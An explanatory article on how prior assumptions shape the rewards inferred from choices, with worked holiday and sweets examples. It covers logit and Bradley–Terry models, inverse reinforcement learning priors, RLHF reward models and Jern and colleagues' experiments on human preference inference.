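# How prior assumptions about preferences shape the rewards inferred from human choices

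## What a choice reveals about preferences and what it leaves open

Inverse reward learning is the attempt to infer what a person wants from what they chose. Economists do this with records of purchases and journeys, AI companies do it with people's judgments of pairs of chatbot answers, and most people do it informally when they pick a present for a friend. In each case, several quite different sets of likes and dislikes usually fit the same choice, so the observer has to assume something about people's tastes to decide among them.

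If a traveller books a week at a lake rather than a week in a city, the booking shows that the lake ranked higher at that moment. It does not show whether the traveller dislikes cities or likes them almost as much as lakes, since a strong preference and a near tie lead to the same reservation. It also leaves open whether mountains and beaches would have appealed. As Orhun and Urminsky (2013) note in *Conditional Projection*, people can often see others' choices but not the evaluations behind them.

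A reward function assigns each option a number for how much the person wants it. Economists call this a utility function. The menu, or choice set, contains the options the person chose from, here the lake and the city. The prior is what the observer assumes about the person's rewards before seeing the choice, and the posterior is what the observer believes about them after combining the prior with the choice.

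What a choice reveals about preferences depends on the other options available. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, give the example of Alice, who orders a boxed lunch containing an eggplant sandwich and a cookie. The other boxes hold turkey with cake and tuna with an apple. Alice may love eggplant, or she may have put up with it to get the cookie. If every box had come with a cookie, the cookie would not explain why she chose this one.

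### From rewards to choices

To reason backwards from a choice, the observer first needs a model that runs forwards, from rewards to choices. The simplest one has people always take the option with the highest reward. Real people are less regular than that, and the same person may choose differently from the same menu on different days. The standard way to allow for this is the logit choice model, in which an option's chance of being chosen is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

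P(i | r, M) = exp(r(i)) / Σ exp(r(j)), with the sum running over every option j in M

Here M is the menu, i is one option on it, r is the reward function, and r(i) is the number it gives to option i. The left side reads "the probability of choosing i, given rewards r and menu M". The exponential turns every reward, positive or negative, into a positive number, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. With only two options the formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which simplifies to

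P(lake over city) = σ(r(lake) − r(city)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If the lake and the city have equal rewards, the traveller books the lake half the time. If the lake's reward is 1 point higher, the chance rises to 73 percent, and if it is 2 points higher, the chance rises to 88 percent. A traveller who prefers the city by half a point still books the lake 38 percent of the time, so one booking doesn't conclusively show even which option the person usually prefers.

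The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) sets out a derivation of the formula. Suppose each option's r(i) has a separate random disturbance added to it, and the chooser takes the option with the larger total. If the disturbances follow the standard Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the result is exactly the logit formula. Researchers disagree about what the disturbance stands for. In the economic models that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys, the chooser always picks the best option, but for reasons the observer cannot fully see. The traveller's sister may live near the lake, for example. Some machine learning methods treat the same randomness as error on the chooser's part, or as a taste for varying one's behaviour. The probabilities are the same in a case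 as simple as the holiday, but an odd choice reflects a real, hidden reason on the economic reading and is a mistake on the error reading.

### Bayes' rule

Turning the model around takes one more formula, Bayes' rule. If c is the choice the observer saw, then

P(r | c, M) = P(c | r, M) × P(r) / P(c | M)

The prior, P(r), is how plausible the observer found each possible reward function before seeing the choice. The likelihood, P(c | r, M), is the logit probability of the choice under that reward function. The left side of the equation is the posterior. The denominator, P(c | M), is the average probability of the choice over all the reward functions the observer considered possible, weighted by their prior plausibility.

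That denominator determines how much the observer learns from a choice. Jern and colleagues compare two choices of sweets. In the first, a person chooses a bag of four different sweets, including sweet X, over a single sweet of another kind. Almost anyone would do this, so the likelihood is close to the average for nearly every reward function, and the posterior hardly moves from the prior. In the second, a person chooses a single X over four other single sweets. Only someone who is fond of X is likely to do that, so the observer's estimate of how much they like X rises sharply.

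The method also depends on the forward model being roughly right. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman describe preference inference as inverting a model of near-optimal choice. They note that people depart from this model by holding false beliefs, planning badly and changing their minds as a reward draws near. A traveller who wrongly believed that the city hotel had no heating might have booked the lake while preferring the city. An observer who leaves such errors out of the model will mistake them for preferences.

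### Why choices fix only differences

Adding the same number k to every reward on the menu changes no choice probability. Each exponential exp(r(i)) becomes exp(r(i) + k), which equals exp(k) × exp(r(i)). The factor exp(k) appears in the numerator and in every term of the sum in the denominator, so it cancels. The Bradley–Terry form makes this easy to see because it contains only the difference between the two rewards.

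Three possible travellers in the holiday case show why this matters. Zero stands for the reward of staying at home, which was not an option.

| Reward of lake | Reward of city | Chance of booking the lake | What the traveller is like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 73% | Enjoys both kinds of holiday a great deal |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 73% | Mildly likes lakes, would rather stay at home than visit a city |
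| −2 | −3 | 73% | Would rather stay at home than take either trip |

The booking is equally likely for all three travellers, so the likelihood term in Bayes' rule is the same for each, and the observer ranks them afterwards just as the prior did. More bookings from the same menu would not change this ranking. A long record would reveal how often the traveller takes the lake, and the logarithm of the odds would then equal the difference in reward, but the level of both rewards would remain as uncertain as it was at the start. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this problem is general. For several common kinds of data, including expert demonstrations and comparisons, more than one reward function often fits equally well even with unlimited data.

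Offering different options helps somewhat. If staying at home had been an option, the third traveller would have booked the lake only 11 percent of the time, so a lake booking would be strong evidence that the person choosing does not have that traveller's preferences. It would distinguish much less well between the first two travellers, who disagree about whether cities are pleasant and would have booked the lake 72 and 51 percent of the time.

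Choices leave open the unit of reward as well as its zero point. The formula above assumes that the size of the random disturbance is fixed, but doubling both the disturbance and every reward does not change any of the choice probabilities. A reward difference of 2 is therefore meaningful only relative to how erratic the chooser is, and a steady person with mild preferences can have the same choice probabilities as an erratic person with strong ones.

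Analysts usually supply the missing zero point by picking one option, treating its reward as known, and measuring the other rewards relative to it. Zeng and colleagues note that this is enough to make the best-fitting reward function unique. The convention is harmless if the only aim is to predict choices from similar menus. Rawat and Rust warn that it is "far from innocuous" in the problems they study, where each action affects the situations a person meets later. In those problems, an analyst can shift reward between the present situation and later ones in infinitely many ways without changing the predicted behaviour. The resulting reward functions fit the observed choices equally well but can give different predictions once the surroundings change, and predicting behaviour after such a change is often the reason for inferring rewards.

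### Exclusive options and exclusive likings

The logit model requires options that exclude one another. The traveller has one free week, and spending it at the lake means not spending it in the city. This requirement is not very restrictive, because an analyst can always add a combination, such as "three days at each", as a further option. The probabilities of the options sum to one, so anything that makes the lake more likely makes the city less likely.

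Raising the reward r(lake) leaves r(city) unchanged, so both can be high. A traveller who chose the lake may also enjoy cities enormously but have had only one week. "She took the lake and not the city" is easily confused with "she likes lakes and not cities". The holiday example comes from consumer research by Barasz, Kim and John (2016). *The Role of (Dis)similarity in (Mis)predicting Others' Preferences* reports that people readily say they enjoy both rustic lake holidays and chic city ones, but tend to assume that someone else who likes one will not enjoy the other.

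In Bayes' rule, that assumption is part of the prior. A prior over someone's rewards covers both how popular each thing is and how the person's preferences are structured. On popularity, Jern and colleagues note that a realistic prior would treat cookies as more likely to be liked than eggplant. Preference structure is how a person's preferences fit together, including how many things they like and whether liking one goes with liking or disliking another. Two observers can agree completely about the popularity of lakes and cities and still disagree about preference structure.

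A narrow prior is the assumption that a person likes few things, all of them similar. An observer with this prior who learns of the lake booking infers that the traveller likes cabins, canoes and forest walks, and little else. An exclusive prior is the assumption that liking one option rules out liking the other, so a high reward for the lake implies a low one for the city. An exclusive prior need not be narrow, because it concerns only a particular pair of options, and the observer might believe that the traveller also likes beaches, deserts and ski resorts. A broad prior is the assumption that a person may well like several dissimilar things, so evidence that the traveller likes lakes is not evidence that they dislike cities.

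These priors can lead to very different estimates of how much the traveller would enjoy a city, and the booking does little to settle which prior is correct. If the observer initially favours neither destination, then by symmetry a lake booking has a probability of one half under every prior, so observing it doesn't favour one prior over another.

### Where this kind of inference is used

Economists infer preferences mainly to predict how people would respond to conditions that have not yet occurred. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has changed so little that past data could not show the effect of a cut. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then calculated what those owners would do under other taxes. Gillingham's team concluded that a lower tax on new cars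 combined with a higher one on petrol could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Marketing researchers have their own methods for estimating what consumers want from their choices.

Computer scientists arrived at much the same mathematics through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain a record of skilled behaviour, such as a person driving. A machine can use that function to pursue the same rewards in new situations. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is by Barnes and colleagues (2024), who fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

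Some of these methods use an explicit prior. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) introduced one that starts with a prior over reward functions and applies Bayes' rule to the observed behaviour. They also showed that an earlier method has an implicit prior. Its description never mentions one, but it gives the same answer as a Bayesian method whose prior favours sparse rewards, in which most features of a situation have no effect on the reward.

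AI developers use the two-option formula on a large scale when they train chatbots from human feedback. A labeller, usually a paid worker following written instructions, reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. From many such comparisons the developer trains a reward model, a network that assigns a score r(x, a) to any answer a to any prompt x. Training adjusts the network so that the Bradley–Terry formula gives high probability to the labellers' choices, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where a is the chosen answer and b the rejected one. The chatbot then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for changing the chatbot too much from its starting version.

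Direct preference optimisation, which Zeng and colleagues also cover, is a shortcut that fits the chatbot to the comparisons without a separate reward model, though it relies on the same formula. Another shortcut, which many newer teams use according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is to replace human verdicts with those of another AI system. In either case, the data have the same limits as the holiday booking. Some early projects asked labellers to grade their preference on an eight-point scale but kept only which answer won, discarding how strongly the labellers preferred it. The winning answer is also only better than the one beside it. Lambert points out that every answer on offer may be wrong, in which case the labeller is like the third traveller, picking the less unwelcome of two trips.

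## How the prior fills in what one choice leaves open

Suppose that every traveller likes lakes, cities or both. A destination has a reward of 1 if the traveller likes it and 0 if not. The traveller chooses between a lake and a city by the logit model, with each reward first multiplied by a sensitivity of 2. The higher the sensitivity, the more reliably a person takes the better option. Here, a traveller who likes only lakes books the lake 88 percent of the time. The figure is 12 percent for one who likes only cities and 50 percent for one who likes both.

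Three observers see the same traveller book a trip to the lake, and each wants to know whether the traveller would also enjoy a city. They agree that lakes and cities are equally popular and disagree only about how preferences are structured. With two destinations, a narrow prior gives a low probability of liking both, and an exclusive prior gives a probability of zero.

| Prior | Likes both | Likes only lakes | Likes only cities | Likes cities, before the booking | Likes cities, after the booking |
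|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Narrow | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Exclusive | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

To get the last column, the observer multiplies the prior probability of each type of traveller by that type's chance of booking the lake. Under the broad prior this gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.300 for people who like both, 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.176 for people who like only lakes, and 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.024 for people who like only cities. These add up to 0.5, and dividing each by 0.5 gives posterior probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. The first and third types like cities, so the probability that the traveller likes cities is 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65. Under the narrow prior, the same steps give posterior probabilities of 0.10, 0.79 and 0.11, so the probability that the traveller likes cities is 0.21.

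The observers also disagree if they report only the most probable type instead of an average. The observer with the broad prior concludes that the traveller likes both destinations, and the observer with the narrow prior concludes that the traveller likes only lakes.

### Why one forced choice says nothing about breadth

The booking does not change the probability that the traveller likes both destinations, which stays at 0.60, 0.10 and 0 under the three priors. Someone who likes both has a 0.5 chance of booking the lake, and the average chance over all types is also 0.5, because the prior treats the destinations alike. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the probability of "both" by 0.5/0.5, or 1. The booking only shifts probability from "only cities" to "only lakes".

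This holds for any sensitivity and for more than two levels of reward. Every reward function has a mirror image in which the rewards of the lake and the city are swapped. If a person with the original function books the lake with probability p, a person with the mirror image books it with probability 1 − p. A symmetric prior gives the two functions equal weight, so the booking makes one more probable and the other less probable by the same amount. Any feature that the two functions share therefore keeps its prior probability. Such features include the number of destinations the traveller likes, the sum of the two rewards, and the size of the gap between them. Because the gap is one of these features, a single forced choice shows which option the person probably prefers but not how strongly.

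If b is the prior probability of liking both, the probability that someone who booked the lake also likes cities is

b + 0.12 × (1 − b)

The 0.12 accounts for people who like only cities but booked the lake anyway. If nobody did that, the answer would be exactly b, the number the observer started with.

The result changes if the observer believes that some tastes are more common than others, for example that 40 percent of travellers like both cities and lakes, 50 percent like only cities and 10 percent like only lakes. A lake booking then raises the probability that the traveller likes both from 0.40 to 0.58, because few people like only lakes and those who like only cities seldom book one. A city booking lowers it to 0.31. The choice is now evidence about whether the traveller likes both, but only because of what the observer already believed about how common each taste is.

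### Graded rewards

Liking is usually a matter of degree, so a common approach is to give the two rewards a joint normal distribution, each with mean m and variance 1, and with correlation ρ between them. The mean m is how much the observer expects a traveller to enjoy either trip, relative to staying at home, which has reward zero. The correlation expresses preference structure. If ρ is positive, people who enjoy lakes more than average also tend to enjoy cities more than average, and if it is negative, they tend to enjoy cities less than average.

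If the traveller always takes the option with the higher reward, the expected reward of the rejected city is

E[r(city) | lake chosen] = m − √((1 − ρ)/π) ≈ m − 0.564√(1 − ρ)

The city's reward equals the average of the two rewards minus half the gap between them, r(lake) − r(city). With equal variances, the average is independent of the gap, so the booking leaves the average's expected value at m. The gap has mean 0 and variance 2(1 − ρ), and learning that it is positive raises its expected value to 2√((1 − ρ)/π). The booking therefore lowers the city's expected reward by half that amount and raises the lake's by the same half. Random error in the traveller's choice would make both changes smaller.

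| Correlation ρ | Change in the city's expected reward | Result if m = 1 | Result if m = 0.5 | Result if m = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 | −0.56 | 0.44 | −0.06 | −0.56 |
| −0.8 | −0.76 | 0.24 | −0.26 | −0.76 |

An observer who starts at m = 1 still expects the traveller to prefer a city trip to staying at home, even if lakes and cities appeal to opposite kinds of people. An observer who starts at m = 0 expects the traveller to prefer staying at home, even if the two tastes nearly always go together. The largest possible fall is 0.80, at ρ = −1, so the correlation can determine whether the city counts as disliked only when m lies between 0 and 0.80. Outside that range, m alone determines it.

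A common default is m = 0, which makes the rejected option look disliked whatever the person chose. Lowering m to −1 gives the chosen lake a negative expected reward too, under all three correlations, so the observer infers that the traveller dislikes both lakes and picked the one they dislike less.

### Options that were not on the menu

The booking can also change what the observer expects about a destination the traveller was not offered. Let C be such a destination, with the same mean and variance, and let c₁ be its correlation with the lake and c₂ its correlation with the city. Then

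E[r(C) | lake chosen] ≈ m + 0.564 × (c₁ − c₂)/√(1 − ρ)

Suppose C is a mountain cabin whose reward has a correlation of 0.7 with the lake's. If the city's reward is uncorrelated with both, the cabin's expected reward rises by 0.39. Now suppose that the lake's and city's rewards have a correlation of −0.8, and that the cabin is related to the city only through its resemblance to the lake, so c₂ is 0.7 × −0.8 = −0.56. The cabin's expected reward then rises by 0.53. If the correlation between lake and city is 0.8 instead, it rises by 0.18. In all three cases the cabin gains 70 percent of what the lake gains, and the lake gains most when the observer expects its reward to be negatively correlated with the city's.

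Only the difference between c₁ and c₂ matters, so the estimated reward of a desert tour that is equally unlike lakes and cities doesn't change. An observer with a narrow prior may conclude from the booking that the traveller likes lakes, cabins and little else. The inference about cabins comes from the choice combined with an assumption about similarity, while the low estimate for deserts was already in the prior.

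### The sparse prior in inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem, but with many more options. The observer sees a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation (or "state"), and wants to infer the reward of each state. Many reward functions fit the same policy. Choi and Kim note in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that one of them gives every state the same reward, which makes any behaviour optimal.

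Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first worked out the full set of reward functions that fit a known policy and then proposed ways of picking one. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, write out the version for a finite set of states. Among the reward functions that make the expert's action at least as good as any other in every state, it picks the one that maximises

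Σ [value of the expert's action − value of the next-best action] − λ Σ |r(s)|

Both sums run over all states s. The value of an action includes later rewards, with distant ones counting for less, and no reward may exceed a fixed limit in size. The first sum favours rewards under which the expert's actions are clearly right. The second penalises the total size of the rewards, with a weight λ that the analyst chooses. A state has a nonzero reward only if that reward separates the expert's actions from the alternatives by enough to outweigh the penalty. The resulting reward function is usually sparse, with most states at exactly zero.

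Zhu and colleagues prove that when the penalty weight λ is at or above a critical value, the best solution is a reward of zero everywhere, whatever the expert did. They suggest setting λ just below that value to get the simplest reward function that still explains some of the behaviour. In a test on a 16-by-16 grid with λ set to 2, the recovered rewards had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true ones (1 is a perfect match in pattern, and random rewards would score about 0). The best policy under the recovered rewards matched the true best policy in 94 percent of the squares.

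For the single lake booking, the same recipe maximises r(lake) − r(city) − λ(|r(lake)| + |r(city)|). Let every reward lie between −1 and 1. The solution gives the lake a reward of 1 and the city −1 for any λ below 1, and gives both 0 for any λ above 1. The solution never has the traveller liking both, because a positive reward for the city reduces the difference between the rewards and adds to the penalty. Destinations that were not on the menu get a reward of 0.

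Sparse and narrow priors both assume that people care about few things, but only the narrow prior assumes that those things are similar. Under a sparse prior, a traveller who likes only lakes and opera is as likely as one who likes only lakes and canoes.

The method also has difficulty with people who pursue several goals in turn, because it searches for one reward function under which every observed action is the best available. Zhu and colleagues warn that when an expert alternates between conflicting goals, the solution is likely to be zero everywhere, which would make the expert appear to have no goals. They propose dividing the record into stretches and inferring a separate reward function for each. An animal that runs for food and later for water would then have one reward function for the food stretch and another for the water stretch, provided the analyst can tell where the first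 ends and the second begins.

### Normal, uniform and other priors

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir use a small network of states to show why Bayes' rule is useful here. An expert keeps returning to state 1. The expert may want to be there, or may want to reach state 2 or state 3, since the expert's action in state 1 leads to each of them 30 percent of the time. Three quite different reward functions fit this behaviour, so giving only one would hide the uncertainty.

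Their method works with several priors, each suited to a different kind of problem:

| Prior on each state's reward | When they recommend it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between a lower and an upper limit | Nothing is known beyond the range | Every level of reward is equally plausible |
| Normal, centred on zero | Most states have negligible rewards | Small rewards are common and large ones rare |
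| Laplacian, centred on zero | Most states have negligible rewards | As for the normal prior, but with a sharper peak at zero and more room for a few large rewards |
| Beta, with peaks at both ends of the range | Planning problems with a goal to reach | A state is worth either a lot or very little |

The Laplacian prior is implicit in Ng and Russell's method. Its logarithm falls in proportion to |r(s)|, so finding the most probable reward function under it means subtracting a multiple of Σ|r(s)|, which is their penalty. The beta prior comes closest to the like-or-not rewards of the holiday example. Ramachandran and Amir intend it for problems where a few states have high rewards and most have low ones, but the formula they give is symmetric. It favors rewards near either extreme and makes high ones as common as low ones.

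All four priors treat the states as independent, which in the normal example means setting ρ to zero. Independent priors can still lead to broad or narrow conclusions. Suppose that a traveller likes each destination independently with probability 0.75, and that the observer rules out people who like neither. The probabilities of "both", "only lakes" and "only cities" are then 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, which is the broad prior in the first table. If the probability of liking each destination is 0.18, they become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45, which is the narrow prior. An observer who assumes that people like few things will therefore doubt that a lake lover likes cities, even without assuming that the two preferences are related. Independence cannot produce the exclusive prior, in which liking one destination rules out liking the other.

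Even a uniform prior, which looks neutral, affects whether the rejected option counts as disliked. Suppose a traveller who always picks the option with the higher reward books a trip to the lake rather than the city, and staying at home has a reward of 0. If the prior treats the rewards of the lake and the city as independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the city's expected reward after the booking is −1/3, which implies that the traveller would rather stay at home than visit the city. If the range is 0 to 1 instead, the expected reward is +1/3, which implies the opposite.

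Choi and Kim show that many other methods, like Ng and Russell's, amount to a search for the most probable reward function under an implicit prior. That prior is a normal distribution for maximum margin planning. It is uniform for maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and for the version of Ng and Russell's method that works from samples of behaviour. The two versions of Ng and Russell's method therefore make different assumptions about rewards.

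Choi and Kim also measured how much the prior matters. They divided a 24-by-24 grid into 36 regions, drew a reward for each region from a normal distribution, and supplied ten demonstrations of 50 steps each. Their method's estimates were at a distance of 4.45 from the true rewards with a uniform prior and 0.83 with the correct normal prior. The policies based on the two sets of estimates were almost equally good, falling short of the expert's by 0.13 and 0.16. The demonstrations were enough to reproduce the behaviour under either prior, but most of the improvement in the reward estimates came from knowing the distribution that had generated the rewards, which nobody knows for real people.

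### Priors that link one reward to another

To express similarity or opposition, a prior has to connect the rewards of different states. Ramachandran and Amir give one example, for adventure games in which a player explores a dungeon. Each state is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the player has the key and whether the door is locked. States that differ in a single fact are neighbours, and neighbours are likely to have similar rewards. Once the player has the treasure, for instance, it no longer matters whether the door is locked. They use an Ising prior, borrowed from the physics of magnets:

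P(r) ∝ exp(−J Σ r(s)r(s′) − H Σ r(s))

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states and the second over all states. J corresponds to ρ in the holiday example. With the signs as written, a negative J makes neighbours alike, while a positive J makes them opposed, giving something like an exclusive prior. H raises or lowers all the rewards together, much as m did. In tests on generated games, the Ising prior recovered rewards significantly better than the uniform and normal priors did. This is evidence that an accurate assumption about structure helps, but it does not show how to find one for a person's tastes.

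*Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) uses a "structured prior", which is a joint prior on what a person wants and how the person behaves. It combines a prior on reward functions with a prior on policies that depends on the reward function. In the paper's experiments, the policy follows the logit rule, and its unknown sensitivity has a gamma prior with mean 1. The prior on rewards is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent from state to state, so the structured prior links wanting to acting but does not link liking one thing to liking another.

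Not knowing the sensitivity makes a choice less informative. If the three observers of the lake booking replace the fixed sensitivity of 2 with this gamma prior, they expect the traveller to choose a liked destination over an unliked one only 69 percent of the time. Their probabilities that the traveller likes cities rise from 0.65, 0.21 and 0.12 to 0.72, 0.38 and 0.31. The probability of "both" again does not change.

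On randomly generated problems, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis found that policies based on their inferred rewards served the demonstrator's true preferences better than the demonstrator's own behaviour did. Their implementation of Ramachandran and Amir's method did worse. They believed the cause was its "very restrictive prior", but they did not test this separately. The problems' rewards also came from the same family of distributions that Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's method assumed. They left two kinds of prior for later work, those under which nearby states have related rewards and those that an observer learns from a whole population.

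Assumptions about error can reverse the apparent preference. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) consider someone who goes to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model that treats departures from the best choice as random error infers that this person prefers doughnuts. Their model also allows that the person may plan to reach the café but give in to temptation on passing the shop, and it assigns a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. This probability rises as the prior makes large random errors less likely, because temptation then becomes the better explanation of the visits to the shop.

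### When more data overrides the prior

A prior enters Bayes' rule once, while each new choice adds another likelihood. Observers with very different priors will therefore reach similar conclusions if the choices they see are more probable under one account of the person than under another. Suppose the traveller, whose sensitivity is known to be 2, books the lake one year and the city the next. The probability of "both" rises from 0.60 to 0.78 under the broad prior and from 0.10 to 0.21 under the narrow one. After twenty bookings, ten of each, it is above 0.99 under both priors. A single forced choice carries no information about breadth, but repeated choices do because people who like both destinations divide their bookings, while people who like only one mostly book that one.

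The two observers come to agree much more slowly if the sensitivity is unknown, because the one with the narrow prior can explain an even split by supposing that the traveller likes only lakes and chooses erratically. Under the gamma prior, after twenty evenly divided bookings, the probability of "both" is 0.79 for the broad observer and 0.21 for the narrow one. These probabilities are about the same as those after two bookings when the sensitivity was known.

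An observer who holds the exclusive prior can never come to believe "both", because the prior assigns it a probability of zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero. The observer must attribute even a thousand evenly divided bookings to chance or error. If the prior gave "both" a probability of one in a million, the same bookings would eventually persuade the observer.

More data also cannot correct a prior when the competing reward functions predict the same choices. Suppose the observer adds a fourth type of traveller, who likes neither destination and so books the lake half the time, just like the traveller who likes both. However many bookings the observer sees, the ratio between the probabilities of "both" and "neither" stays the same as in the prior. The normal example has the same limit, because choices determine only the gap between the two rewards. Once the gap is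 known, the expected reward of the city is m minus half the gap, which still depends on m but no longer on the correlation ρ. If the lake is better by 1 point, an observer who began with m = 1 estimates the city's reward at 0.5, and one who began with m = 0 estimates it at −0.5.

Ng and Russell's penalty can be just as persistent. Their basic method starts from a complete policy, so watching the expert for longer would add no information, and the analyst's choice of λ would still fix the balance between fit and simplicity.

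Learning more about the rewards then requires a different kind of observation. For people who choose by a version of the logit rule, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that it helps to observe choices made with the same rewards under two different discount factors, which set how much later rewards count, or in sufficiently different environments. A wrong reward function that fits the choices in one setting will usually fail to fit them in the other. The traveller's case needs only a simpler observation of whether they would accept a week in the city if the alternative were staying at home.

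## How people infer preferences from a single choice

People's guesses about a friend's tastes could follow the pattern that Bayes' rule produces, even though people do not write down a prior and a likelihood. Jern and colleagues tested this with imaginary choices among bags of sweets and sets of electric shocks.

In the model, the reward of a bag is the sum of the rewards of the sweets in it, and people choose among bags according to the logit formula. The observer gives each sweet's reward an independent normal prior with mean 4 and standard deviation 2. The prior mean for shocks is −4. Participants knew nothing about which sweets or shocks people generally prefer, so all sweets have the same prior, as do all shocks.

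### Ranking choices by strength of evidence

In Experiment 1, 85 students at Carnegie Mellon University each received 47 cards. Each card showed the options a person had and the one they chose, which always included an item X. Forty-three students saw choices involving sweets and ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X. The other 42 saw choices involving shocks to different parts of the body and ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person could tolerate X.

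The table below shows seven of the choices among sweets. They are ranked from 1, the weakest evidence of liking X, to 47, the strongest. The last two columns show the chance that a person would make each choice.

| What the person chose | Students' average rank | Model's expected reward for X | Chance if X is the favourite of five sweets | Average chance over all possible tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
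| X, with nothing else on offer | 6.3 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| X and three other sweets, over one sweet | 12.6 | 4.00 | 1.00 | almost 1 |
| X over one other sweet | 30.5 | 4.61 | 0.83 | 1 in 2 |
| X over two other single sweets | 37.7 | 4.88 | 0.71 | 1 in 3 |
| X over three other single sweets | 40.6 | 5.05 | 0.62 | 1 in 4 |
| X over four other single sweets | 42.3 | 5.16 | 0.55 | 1 in 5 |
| X over a bag of four other sweets | 44.4 | 5.73 | 0.003 | 1 in 1,556 |

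The students' average ranking of all 47 choices had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the model's ranking by expected reward, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order. For shocks the correlation was 0.90. Jern and colleagues also ranked the choices by the probability that X was the person's favourite item, which gave correlations of 0.98 and, for shocks, 0.93.

The logit formula was not essential. A probit model, which replaces the Gumbel disturbances with normal ones, gave correlations of 0.97 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks. A cruder rule, in which the chance of choosing an option rises linearly with its reward, gave 0.96 for sweets and 0.71 for shocks.

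Ranking the choices by likelihood alone, as in the fourth column of the table, did far worse. Its correlations with the students' rankings were −0.51 for sweets and −0.28 for shocks. The likelihood is highest when the person had no alternative, because someone offered a single bag is certain to take it. It falls as the menu grows, since a lover of X might take one of the extra sweets instead. Giving up four sweets to get X is the most telling choice in the set, but this method ranks it as the weakest evidence. Its likelihood is almost zero because even people who like X best would nearly always take the bag of four.

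Bayes' rule avoids this by dividing the likelihood by the average chance of the choice. Before any choice, X has a probability of 0.20 of being the favourite of the five sweets. This rises to 0.20 × 0.83/0.50 = 0.33 if the person takes X over one other sweet, and to 0.20 × 0.55/0.20 = 0.55 if they take it over four other single sweets. The second increase is larger because people whose favourite is X are about two-thirds as likely to pick it from five sweets as from two, while people with other favourites are only about a quarter as likely.

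Surprise alone is also a poor predictor of people's inferences. Ranking the choices by how improbable they were on average gave correlations of 0.74 and 0.59. One card showed a person choosing among four bags, each holding X and a different second sweet. Each bag had a one-in-four chance of being picked, so any choice was fairly surprising, but it gave no information about the person's preference for X.

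The students' rankings differed from the model's in places. Someone offered only one bag reveals as little about X as someone choosing among bags that all contain X, but the students ranked the single-bag cards lower. Jern and colleagues suggest that these cards stood out because the person clearly had no choice to make. Sweets that every bag shares also make no difference in the model, but adding three of them to a choice of X over one other sweet lowered the students' average rank for that choice from 30.5 to 26.1.

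Students agreed less about shocks than about sweets. The average correlation between one student's ranking and the group's was 0.76 for shocks and 0.90 for sweets. Students disagreed partly about what counts as tolerating X. Someone who accepts shocks A and X together rather than the single shock B must find both A and X fairly mild. Someone who picks X from the single shocks X, A and B may find all of them very painful and X slightly less so. The expected reward of X is higher given the first choice, but the probability that X is the most tolerable shock is higher given the second. Ten students ranked the cards mostly by the expected reward of X and 13 by the probability that X was the most tolerable shock. Neither criterion fitted another six students well, and the remaining ten formed no sizeable group.

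### Rules of thumb about choices

Older psychological accounts did not model how people choose. Correspondent inference theory (Jones and Davis, 1965) holds that observers attend to attributes that the chosen option does not share with the others, such as the cookie in Alice's boxed lunch. Newtson (1974) derived two rules from it. A choice is stronger evidence that someone likes a distinctive attribute of the chosen option when that option has fewer other distinctive attributes, and when the rejected options have more of them.

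These rules sometimes conflict, and the theory has no way to resolve this. In Newtson's experiment, people judged why someone had spent a Friday night babysitting for a professor rather than going to the beach or working in the library. Jern and colleagues repeated the comparisons in Experiment 2, using sweets and 160 online participants. In the case where the rules conflict, Lee takes a bag holding X and A over two other bags of two sweets each, while Rachel takes X alone over two other single sweets. One rule implies that Lee has the stronger preference for X because he gives up more sweets, while the other implies that Rachel does because she gets only X. Participants in both experiments judged that the person in Rachel's position had the stronger preference, a result Newtson could not explain.

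Under the logit model, the choices are slightly stronger evidence that Rachel likes X than that Lee does. Suppose that each sweet has a reward of 2 with probability 0.4 and a reward of 1 otherwise. The probability that X has a reward of 2 then rises from 0.4 to 0.56 for Rachel and 0.54 for Lee. Rachel's probability is higher because no other option on her menu can beat X if it has a reward of 2 for her. Even if X has a reward of 2 for Lee, a bag of two sweets with that reward would beat a bag containing X and a sweet with a reward of 1.

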